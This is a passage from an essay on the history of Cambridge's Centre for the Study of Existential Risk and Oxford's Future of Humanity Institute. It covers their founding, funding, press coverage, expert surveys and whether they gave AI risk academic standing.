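Price was soon to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. He noticed that the subject suited a chair named after Russell, who had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war. He already knew Rees, the master of Trinity, who had written *Our Final Century* in 2003. Price thought he might be useful as a "catalyst" between the two men and their circles.

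According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price met Tallinn privately soon after the conference and then spoke to Rees. The two professors arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that all three could meet, and at that meeting they agreed to set up a centre.

Price dates the centre's start, at least online, to the launch of a website in June 2012. Muehlhauser had already told LessWrong readers about the centre in April, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge* (2012), a post on the forum. He thought good people were involved, but that the results would depend "hugely on who they pick to run the thing".

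Price's chair allowed him to propose a centre from inside the university. Rees brought scientific authority as a former president of the Royal Society and also widened the subject. Hebden credits his influence for the centre's early interest in synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale. Tallinn brought money and knew the arguments about AI risk much better than the other two. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*, he had also invested in DeepMind and served as a director, so he knew people who were trying to build general AI as well as people who feared it.

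None of the three did research on AI. Price wrote that he claimed no great expertise and had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. In 2005, Bostrom had several papers on existential risk but only a postdoctoral post. The Cambridge founders had far more academic rank than he did then, but had published much less on AI.

### The case they made

In August 2012, before the centre existed, its founders Price and Tallinn published *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. They compared AI to a suspicious package that might explode, and quoted Vinge, who was asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people and replied, "Yes, but only briefly". They pointed out that, unlike with an ordinary package, people still have some say over what this one will contain.

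The founders called the venture the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk on their website. They wrote that the seriousness of the risks was hard to assess, and that this "in itself seems a cause for concern, given how much is at stake". The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* repeated the line. CSER's *About us* page still quotes their aim of steering "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards securing a long-term future for the species. They were also open about wanting to use some of the university's scientific reputation.

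Concern about a risk that nobody can calculate also requires some reason to think the danger is real, since nobody can calculate the risk of dropping a pencil either. The founders offered several such reasons for AI.

The University of Cambridge announced the plan on 25 November 2012 in an article that opened with Good's 1965 paper, which the press office wrongly said had appeared in *New Scientist*. Price and Tallinn argued that biology has already shown that matter can think in a container the size of a skull, so a thinking machine need not be more complex than a brain. They thought it irresponsible to assume that computers would never reach that complexity. Price illustrated the danger with gorillas, which are dying out because people control the environment in ways that suit themselves, not because people are hostile to them.

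The argument about skulls shows that a thinking machine need not be impossibly large, but not that anyone will learn how to program one. Price conceded in his New York Times essay that working out how brains think might be beyond us for the foreseeable future, but asked whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on that.

In the same essay he gave a fuller argument.

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are products of biological accident. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on a limited supply of energy and evolve from whatever existed before it.
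2. This intelligence accounts for our success as a species and for much of our sense of who we are, and it has stayed about the same for many thousands of years.
3. Technology is likely to let intelligence escape these biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by giving us machines that do what brains do, only faster and better.

Therefore, people will at some point face one of the most important changes in their history, and it is far from clear that the change will be good for them.

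Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji. In his comparison, people have lived on the same mountain for hundreds of generations and dominated the surrounding country from it, but new technology might change its height or raise higher peaks beside it.

The premises support the first half of the conclusion better than the second. If the mountain moves, life will change enormously, but the change could be for the better. Price was concerned mainly because he could find no compelling grounds for confidence. That is enough to justify research, which was all he was asking for, but it doesn't show how likely disaster is. Bostrom had gone further the year before by publishing theses about goals that explained why a machine indifferent to people might harm them.

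Price expected most critics to attack the third premise. Some would say that nobody knows what intelligence is. He told them to look at what it does, and to ask whether machines might do that better. Intelligence gives people more control over their environment than any other species has. Others would say that computers will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. Price replied that machines could be dangerous without doing either. The usual worry was about "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals, such as producing furniture, that take over resources people need to survive.

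Price asked those who pointed to AI's poor record how far they thought machines could get. If machines could match our fish ancestors, or the first mammals, what did biology do next that no machine could ever do? Price had no idea what the answer could be. But a sceptic need not name a step that machines can never take. Each step might be harder than the one before, so that progress slows without meeting a barrier. McDermott had made a similar point against Chalmers.

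In his essay, Price also defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does. He and his colleagues used the term to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. He left out asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which he thought were better studied and probably less dangerous. The scholars he met disagreed about which technological risk to fear most. A Cambridge zoologist worried about designer bacteria being released by mistake or by terrorists, and found the risk from AI comparatively far-fetched.

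Tallinn liked to compare the work to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even if an accident is unlikely. The comparison is slightly too generous, because crash records show that seat belts usually help, while in 2013 nobody had a tested equivalent for AI. CSER was proposing to pay people to look for one.

### The Terminator centre

The university had listed biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change alongside AI, but many journalists wrote about robots. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, collected the headlines, which editors had "invariably illustrated with red-eyed robot heads". They included "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University" and "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk". One editor turned Tallinn's remark in the taxi into "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer" and dropped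 the part about pessimistic moments.

The trade press was no more restrained. ITPro ran the headline *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, and The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) reported that the researchers planned, "believe it or not", to study a robot takeover "Terminator style".

These headlines made the project sound silly and reversed its argument. A robot uprising suggests machines that hate or resent people, as in the films. But further down the BBC's report, Price explained that he was worried about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

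Other reporters kept closer to what the founders had said. Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) included Price's comparison with the way people have endangered other animals. In the *New Scientist* article *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, Coghlan (2012) listed nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change alongside escaped robots, and quoted Rees on threats "stemming from human activity". In *La destruction de l'humanité par la technologie*, an article now on CSER's website, a French writer observed that the destruction of humanity by technology had gone from a film subject to a university discipline.

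The university was partly to blame for the coverage's focus on robots. Its press office began with the ultraintelligent machine, mentioned that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and gave far more space to AI than to any other danger. The coverage also helped make CSER better known. The LessWrong user who wrote the post had not heard of CSER until that November, seven months after Muehlhauser announced it on the same forum.

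Price had anticipated the problem, and admitted in the university's announcement that some of the ideas could seem like science fiction. He argued that if the risks are real, it is "an additional danger" that scholars avoid them for social reasons. He told the news agency AFP that he wanted to push the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community". The Oxford blog's phrase "silliness heuristic" aptly describes the habit he was complaining about, rejecting an idea because it sounds silly. Many ideas that sound silly are also wrong, so his complaint is only a reason to check them.

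Rees responded to a different suspicion, that the centre opposed technology. He told Hebden that CSER wanted developers to make faster progress and that its watchword was "responsible innovation".

### A board to counter "flakiness"

The founders' most practical answer to the headlines was their list of advisers. Price told Hebden that they had chosen people "who are extremely well-respected" to counter any impression of "flakiness". At the time of the announcement, people in science, policy, law, risk and computing were already signing up. The last column of the table gives the date by which CSER's staff or an outside writer had named each adviser.

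| Field | Adviser | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physics | Stephen Hawking | August 2013 |
| Statistics and the public understanding of risk | David Spiegelhalter | August 2013 |
| Genetics and synthetic biology | George Church | August 2013 |
| Philosophy of mind | David Chalmers | August 2013 |
| Cosmology | Max Tegmark | September 2014 |
| Technology business | Elon Musk | September 2014 |

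The last two appear in *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (University of Auckland, 2014), by a writer who had learned of CSER from a talk by Rees. Hebden adds that by 2015 the board also included leading figures in AI and economic theory.

Some of these people had worked on the subject. Chalmers had written on the singularity, and Tegmark had worked with Bostrom on disasters from space. Hawking was much more famous than either, but for his work on black holes. His name could help get a meeting with an editor or a vice-chancellor, but it wasn't evidence that Tallinn was right about AI.

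### Turning an announcement into a centre

Famous advisers did not bring in money by themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university will pay for a centre if its founders are famous enough. Hebden writes that Ó hÉigeartaigh joined the project in November 2012. Sandberg calls him "instrumental" in making CSER real and says he could work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge.

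About nine months after the announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that the founders had gone public before they had a physical centre or long-term funding. They had since found a host, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), which would also provide logistical support. He would manage the new centre for the next six to twelve months while keeping his job at FHI.

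Tallinn paid for this stage. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* put his initial outlay at close to $200,000, about what Shulman thought one FHI researcher cost for two years. CSER spent the money on lectures, workshops, publicity, grant applications and a share of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, rather than on a researcher. FHI used the payment for that time to hire part-time help. This was a sensible use of a small sum, since a successful grant application could establish a centre in a way that hiring one postdoc could not.

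After the announcement, Price approached FHI about raising money together. They submitted the first application in January 2013, asking the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees and Bostrom were to lead it with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for his work on sustainability and on justice between generations. The bid passed the first two rounds, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to hire a full research team in the spring of 2014 if it succeeded. CSER hired nobody that spring, so the bid presumably failed in the last round.

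FHI treated the new centre as one of its highest priorities. Muehlhauser also helped, offering to have some of the volunteers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute) work on CSER's tasks, according to *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Cambridge did not become interested in AI risk independently, since Tallinn had taken much of his argument from Yudkowsky, and Oxford lent the administrator and provided a partner for the first large bid. Rees was the main exception, having come to the subject years earlier through other dangers.

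On 26 February 2014 the three founders gave a free public lecture in Lady Mitchell Hall, a large lecture theatre in Cambridge. The lecture's abstract, in the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* (2014), is about surviving the dangers of our own technology and enjoying its "enormous" benefits, and does not mention AI. According to a notice of the event, *Cambridge (England) lecture*, the centre was still being set up, 15 months after the announcement.

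CSER meanwhile worked as a network. The German government's scientific attaché approached it in October 2013, and they held a meeting on existential risk the following September. In March 2015 CSER began a monthly seminar with a debate about experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Researchers had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for flu in people. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that an escape was unlikely but could kill more than a billion people, and that a year of such research in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. He told Hebden that the work would be too dangerous even if his figure were a thousand times too high, or two deaths per laboratory each year.

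Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who co-wrote the original study, replied that the experiments show which mutations matter and whether vaccines would still work. Governments need to know this before spending millions on antiviral drugs or on killing poultry. CSER could be useful here in a way it could not yet be for AI, because both speakers knew the experiments in detail and disagreed about a quantity that further evidence might settle.

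### The first grants and researchers

On 22 March 2015 CSER (2015) advertised up to four postdoctoral posts on a two-year project called Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk. Applicants could propose their own research in no more than 1,500 words or join one of three projects that were ready to start: the ethics of extreme risk with Dasgupta, methods of spotting new dangers early with the ecologist William Sutherland, and responsible innovation with Robert Doubleday of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. None of the three was specifically about AI. When Ó hÉigeartaigh circulated the notice among effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, he asked them to pass it on to people in disciplines where existential risk was little known.

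CSER says its first postdocs started in September 2015. A larger grant, led by Price, ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* page. His team promised to start with a rough model of what it takes to study and manage such risks, put parts of it into practice and revise it based on what went wrong. Both projects had "extreme technological risk" in their titles. The phrase matched Price's interest in dangers of our own making, and a funder could use it without putting the word "existential" on a grant.

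CSER then published *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* on 5 October 2015. One post was for studying where cost-benefit analysis, the method Posner had used in the 2008 volume, breaks down for existential risks. CSER later thanked several other supporters in *Fundraising Success*, including the Isaac Newton Trust, the Hauser-Raspe Foundation and the Blavatnik Family Foundation.

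Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, reported that the centre had grown from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. Yang Liu worked on decision theory for advanced AI. The others he listed, apart from Price and himself, worked on subjects such as biotechnology, disaster law, population ethics and the culture of science. He said the first grants leaned towards philosophy and social science partly because of the reputations and leadership the centre had started with. Most of these grants didn't allow him to hire administrators, whom he badly needed. The centre's funding would run out in September 2018 unless he found more.

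Soon afterwards, a separate centre received much more money for AI. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh were behind the Cambridge proposal that won a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, which had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*. The grant was £10 million over ten years, according to CSER. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with partners in Oxford, London and Berkeley, and planned to recruit five postdocs in Cambridge to work on areas including technical AI safety and AI policy.

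### Oxford and Cambridge compared

| | FHI | CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Bostrom, a philosopher | Price, a philosopher; Rees, a cosmologist; Tallinn, a programmer and investor |
| Host | Faculty of Philosophy, within the Martin School | CRASSH, a humanities research centre |
| First money | A three-year grant from the Martin School | A gift from Tallinn of close to $200,000 |
| Scope at the start | Catastrophic risks, human enhancement and future technology | Extreme risks from human technology |
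| From announcement to first research staff | Under eight months (Martin's gift in June 2005 to Sandberg's arrival in January 2006) | Nearly three years (November 2012 to September 2015) |

The time for FHI starts at the announcement of Martin's gift, because Bostrom published his first notice about the institute at some point between that announcement and Sandberg's arrival.

Bostrom could hire more quickly than the Cambridge founders, who far outranked him, because Martin had endowed the School before FHI existed. Price, Rees and Tallinn announced their centre before they had the money to run it, and a gift the size of Tallinn's could support fundraising but not a research team. But by the time CSER advertised its first posts, starting this way had given it a name that journalists recognised, a board of famous advisers, and working links with biologists and a foreign government.

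## Judging whether the centres gave AI risk academic standing

CSER's advisers and headlines made it well known, but that is not the same as giving AI risk academic standing. A subject has academic standing when institutions and researchers outside the group that promotes it treat it as worth their time. Five signs of this are fairly easy to check: whether universities pay people to work on the subject, referees approve papers about it, academic panels award money for it, recognised AI researchers take part, and people with no tie to the centres take it up.

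Of these marks, the behaviour of AI researchers and outsiders should count most. A donor can pay for a post, and conference organisers choose their own referees, but neither can make a busy AI researcher change subject.

| Mark | 2005 | End of 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University posts | None for AI risk | Two technical researchers, both at FHI | FHI's researchers, and CSER's first postdocs, mostly on other risks |
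| Peer-reviewed papers | Hardly any | A symposium in a philosophy journal and FHI papers in *Minds and Machines* | A special issue of an AI journal and a workshop paper at a large AI conference |
| Money from academic review | None | None for AI risk in particular | $1.8 million for FHI researchers, but from a non-profit |
| Recognised AI researchers | Scattered warnings | A few speakers, and the AGI community | Stuart Russell in favour, others dismissive |
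| Uptake by outsiders | Very little | Chalmers, his critics and most authors from AGI-Impacts | Growing, often through groups linked to the centres |

### From 2005 to 2015

Researchers were discussing the risk of machines taking over decades before the centres were founded. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay that machines might come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a poll from about 1972, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

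When FHI opened, most AI researchers thought machines with human-level intelligence were remote or impossible, so they had little reason to worry about them. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said it would never happen.

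Between 2005 and 2012, AI risk gained the most academic standing among philosophers. Few AI researchers outside the AGI community had taken it up by 2012, and FHI's host faculty does not seem to have thought highly of the institute.

The doubts outlasted the founding period. Sandberg records that AI practitioners questioned whether there was "any real science" in AI safety, and that FHI's staff responded by attending AI conferences and publishing there. He mentions this just after describing two centres that opened in 2016. His account of the doubts is good evidence, since he had no reason to invent them. He also claims that FHI's response helped make technical AI safety a credible field, but he is judging an institute where he worked for 18 years.

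The funding totals are also hard to interpret. In 2015 FHI's researchers received their $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. The European Research Council gave FHI a more conventional academic award of €2 million, but it was for work on making decisions under extreme uncertainty. The Leverhulme Trust's grant to Cambridge was for research on AI. So academic funders did come to support the subject, about ten years after Martin's gift.

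### Russell's keynote

On 21 and 22 September 2013 Müller held a conference on the Philosophy and Theory of AI (PT-AI) at St Antony's College, Oxford. FHI hosted it together with the future technology programme. The opening speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the most widely recognised AI researchers. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that 1,547 colleges and universities use, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*.

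But PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) gives Russell's subject as "bounded optimality", not AI risk. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, however much calculation it needs to find it. No real machine can do that, so some researchers prefer to ask which program would do best on the hardware it has. This is a question about how to define intelligence, and a researcher could study it without any interest in catastrophe.

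Most of the other speakers had similar interests. The programme lists eight keynotes and 34 shorter talks on topics such as consciousness, robots and the theory of computation. Only a few titles, including "The Machine Uprising Has Been Delayed (Again)", suggest any concern with ethics or danger.

In the proceedings, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) reports that at least two referees reviewed each of the 103 submissions blind, and that a third were accepted. Four of the book's 33 chapters come under "Ethics". FHI had become a respectable host for people who worked on AI, though few of them came to discuss FHI's main concerns.

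FHI did not introduce Russell to the question either. The last chapter of his 1994 textbook, published 11 years before Martin's gift, was called "What if we succeed?", according to Chace in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*. TIME says the question began to preoccupy him around 2013. *AI and Uncertainty* says his idea for a different kind of AI came to him on the Paris Metro in 2014.

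The centres do seem to have given him allies and an audience. In a May 2014 newspaper article that Müller and Bostrom quote, he, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek warned that creating AI might be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. His three co-authors already had links to the centres. Hawking advised CSER, Tegmark had written a paper with Bostrom, and Wilczek had contributed to the 2008 volume.

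A year later Russell gave a public lecture for CSER. According to Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, it covered how to contain a powerful AI and align its values with ours. In 2016 he founded his own centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. By then no other AI researcher of his rank had gone as far in taking up AI risk, and his interest had started from a question of his own.

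### One hundred and seventy answers

In one of the shorter talks at the 2013 conference, Müller reported on a survey that he and Bostrom had just carried out. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they asked four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term because they feared that familiar words such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would link the questionnaire to a particular camp and put people off. Their fear is a sign of how AI researchers regarded the subject.

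The PT-AI group had attended Müller's 2011 conference in Thessaloniki. The AGI group had attended the two Oxford meetings in December 2012. The third group consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the last of the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

| Group | Asked | Answered | Median year for an even chance of such a machine | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
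|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

For the last column, respondents assumed that the machine would exist and divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The 31 per cent is the average probability they gave to the two bad options. It doesn't mean that 31 per cent of them expected things to go badly.

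The overall result also depends heavily on who answered. The PT-AI and AGI groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers, and their members had attended conferences organised by Müller or by Müller and Bostrom. The other two groups averaged about 20 per cent. Müller and Bostrom report the figures for each group and note the gap between theorists and technical researchers, but their abstract gives only the overall result, "about one in three".

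Even so, the most cited authors gave an average probability of 8 per cent to the worst option, an existential catastrophe, which is striking for people with no obvious reason to flatter FHI. But with only 29 answers, a few people can produce such an average. If two had answered 100 per cent and the other 27 had answered 1 per cent, the average would be (200 + 27) / 29, or 7.8 per cent.

Some people refused on principle to answer the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, called it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that others who thought the idea confused had stayed silent, so they pressed 28 of the non-respondents by personal email. Three replied. The dates they gave didn't suggest that non-respondents expected such machines later, but three replies are too few to show much either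 way.

The survey still improved on FHI's informal 2008 poll, which had reached only people at a conference about catastrophe. Some of the most cited people in AI were now willing to put dates and probabilities on a machine that could do most jobs. Half of those who named a year gave 2050 or earlier as the date by which such a machine had an even chance of existing, whereas many at Dartmouth had answered "never", although to a different question. But filling in a survey takes a few minutes and is much less of a commitment than doing research on the subject.

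Later surveys addressed the worst problem, which was relying on people who had attended the organisers' own conferences. Katja Grace, working with FHI's Owain Evans and others, began the project that became AI Impacts, which collects experts' forecasts about AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its surveys of AI researchers drew respondents from two publication venues at first and from six in 2023. Sandberg writes that Grace's first survey, in 2017, again found that researchers gave a significant probability to extremely bad outcomes. By then it had become normal to ask researchers about such outcomes, and FHI deserves some of the credit.

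### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out in 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Ough writes that Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and that Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Parfit reportedly thought it important. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technology. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

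None of the four admirers was an AI researcher. Three were businessmen, and Parfit was a moral philosopher who had been Bostrom's landlord. Their praise shows that the book was influential, but not that it had academic standing, and it may even have hurt the book's standing with some AI researchers. Russell began his 2015 lecture by noting that the news had been full of dire warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates, and that some people in mainstream AI dismissed the concern. Ough adds that Musk's enthusiasm later put FHI's reputation at risk.

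The book helped the subject's standing more slowly, through the money it attracted. Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success, and the new money let the institute hire people who could publish at AI conferences. One was Jan Leike, who after his time at FHI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers of large language models now use it routinely. This work did more to answer the doubts about "real science" than any endorsement could, but it came after 2015.

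Some scholars remain unpersuaded by arguments for existential risk from AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the assumptions behind these arguments in *AI going rogue?* They concluded that focusing on the worst possible outcome hinders regulation of the harm AI already does, and that researchers should instead study how AI is built into society.

### Other explanations

From 2012, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produced rapid progress in AI. AI researchers may simply have begun to worry about powerful machines because they saw this progress.

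This can't explain much of what happened by the end of 2012, because Chalmers's symposium, FHI's first technical posts and the call for papers for AGI-Impacts all came too early. Even in the following months, many experts had not settled on neural networks. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 40 per cent chose neural networks and 48 per cent chose cognitive science.

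The explanation is much stronger for later years. Sandberg writes that advances in machine learning surprised even insiders and partly vindicated FHI's early interest. A sceptic can accept this and add that the advances would have persuaded AI researchers without FHI. In that case, FHI helped by having arguments and trained people ready, which is useful but a smaller contribution than creating the interest.

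Musk's donation is a weaker alternative explanation for AI risk's academic standing. Ough calls it the first major funding for work on AI safety, but Musk gave it after praising Bostrom's book, so it looks partly like a result of FHI's work. Much the same is true of the conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Sandberg calls influential. Tallinn and Tegmark were among FLI's founders, and FHI's researchers took part. FLI deserves credit for bringing together AI researchers whom FHI had not reached on its own, but the people involved overlapped too much for it to count as a separate cause.

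The Singularity Institute has a better claim. Yudkowsky had made the central arguments before Bostrom named and defined them, and Tallinn had learned much of what he knew about AI risk from Yudkowsky. CSER might not have existed without the institute. But hardly anyone had cited the institute's papers by 2011, and although it had readers, it had almost no standing among academics.

The two groups eventually worked together on technical papers. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote a paper with FHI's Armstrong on "corrigibility", meaning that a machine lets people correct it or switch it off. They presented it at a workshop during the conference of the main American AI society. Armstrong had written about the same problem alone in a 2010 FHI report. Joint work like the 2015 paper is hard to credit to either group, and it may be fairest to say that the Singularity Institute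 supplied many of the ideas and FHI found ways to publish them.

### A community that trains its own members

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give a different account of how the field grew. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. In their view, it sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They trace its founding ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

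One argument begins with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models, without ever needing a professor to tell her that AI risk is a serious subject.

If many people entered the field this way, counting its researchers overstates its academic standing, because new members arrive already persuaded and some then referee, fund and cite one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. FHI was part of this world. It supported the blog from which LessWrong grew, carried out some of the first surveys and produced the book that the imaginary student reads.

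This account fits the 2020s better than the founding years. Ahmed and colleagues attribute much of the community's recent growth to the large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. In 2012 the community was much smaller, and FHI was still trying to win over philosophers and AI researchers who had no obligation to it. Their study was also designed to describe how the community works, so we can't use it to judge whether the community would have formed without the centres.

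### What would have to be true

The centres made the difference only if AI risk would have had clearly less academic standing in 2015 had neither been founded. They might not have been founded if James Martin had spent his money on another climate institute and Huw Price had not shared a taxi with Jaan Tallinn.

That is true only if nobody else would have written an academic book like *Superintelligence* at about the same time. It seems likely that nobody would have. Bostrom worked on it for about five years, in a post that left him free to pursue whatever questions came up as he wrote. Chalmers might have written one, but he had other interests, and Yudkowsky had no university post and few academic readers.

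The book would also need to have persuaded people whom Yudkowsky's writings had not. That probably happened with Musk and many ordinary readers. But Yudkowsky's writings had already persuaded Tallinn, which shows that a donor could be persuaded without any university's help.

Finally, the case for the centres depends on AI researchers having been slow to raise the question themselves, and this is its weakest part. Russell had been asking it since 1994, and deep learning gave his colleagues more reason to ask it every year. He would probably have spoken up without the centres, though perhaps later and with fewer allies.

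The centres probably brought academic work on AI risk forward by several years, with nearly all of the credit due to FHI. Until CSER hired its first researchers in 2015, it contributed famous names, some public lectures and a platform for people such as Russell. These helped the subject's reputation but produced little research on AI.

### AI researchers in 2026

In 2026 AI risk is an established research subject, though only partly a university one. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociology paper presented in August, describes AI safety as a space between fields, where people with mixed credentials connect universities and companies. It also examines how researchers use stress tests and other experiments to turn speculation about rogue AI into observable behaviour, the kind of science that practitioners once found missing. But the subject's importance is still disputed. AI ethics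 researchers, who prioritise the harm AI does today, compete with AI safety researchers for money, public attention and a say in what governments and companies count as responsible AI.

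## What the founding choices cost: donors, a small circle and the host faculty

Researchers still argue about how the founders of AI risk research shaped the field. Bostrom started FHI with a technologist's money, a small circle of like-minded colleagues and a base in a philosophy faculty. These were sensible choices for an institute with three years of funding and no reputation. But critics came to think that the donors and the small circle of colleagues had narrowed the field's view of the future, and years of conflict with the faculty ended in FHI's closure.

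### Money from technologists

Much of the money behind the two centres came from fortunes made in computing. Martin had written textbooks about it and Tallinn had worked on Skype. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from FLI's first grants, most of which Musk paid for. Open Philanthropy, later FHI's largest donor, mainly gives away the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Critics suspect that such donors would rather hear about a future superintelligence than about what technology companies do now, and that an institute that depends on their gifts will choose its research to suit them.

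Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and, with its partner Good Ventures, promised up to £13.3 million in 2018. At their maximum, the two gifts total more than three and a half times the main income Sandberg lists for all the years up to 2016. The 2018 gift was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

The donors placed some limits on this money, though Sandberg calls it "generous and unrestricted" and writes that it left FHI free to expand wherever its staff thought they could make the most difference. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. The money was to support research on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity in particular, so Bostrom would have had trouble spending it on the ethics of enhancement.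 It was also to fund a training programme for young researchers until 2021 and scholarships for up to eight graduate students.

But by 2018 he no longer wanted to. The order of events suggests that rich technologists did not choose AI as a focus for FHI. Bostrom began his book in 2009 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when the core grant still came from the Martin School, whose aims ranged from ageing and epidemics to inequality between countries. Musk praised the book before he gave money.

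Funders with no interest in the far future had steered FHI's work more visibly. The European Union wanted reports on enhancement, and FHI had to do research on insurance in return for Amlin's funding. A donor who agreed with Bostrom gave FHI more freedom than these funders did.

That agreement is also the problem, because a foundation that shares an institute's views doesn't need to give it instructions. It can decide which institutes grow. FHI's AI governance programme, started in 2017, became the institute's largest team. People with other ideas about which dangers mattered had to look elsewhere for money on that scale. The donor and the institute also had people in common. Nick Beckstead, who spoke for Open Philanthropy when it announced the 2018 gift, had co-written an FHI report on technological risks four years earlier.

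The most direct testimony about pressure comes from two insiders, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER. When they published a critique of the field in 2021, they wrote in an accompanying post that colleagues had tried to stop them, largely for fear of offending funders. This is evidence that colleagues were afraid, but it doesn't show that any funder would have punished them. Still, a researcher on a two-year contract who expects the next one to depend on the same few foundations has an obvious reason to be careful, and nobody can count how often researchers censor themselves, because it leaves no record.

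The donors probably did not set FHI's agenda, but they made one agenda much bigger than its rivals. They also brought risks. In the summer of 2022 FHI staff were among those travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give away enormous sums. Ough reports that Ord was one of the few who seemed reluctant to get involved. When Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that autumn, the fraud damaged the reputation of everyone associated with him.

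A large gift also could not make FHI independent of Oxford. FHI never spent much of the 2018 money, because the faculty first could not keep up with the hiring and then stopped it. Sandberg concluded that long-term funding with few limits on subject is more valuable than big funding.

### A circle with transhumanist roots

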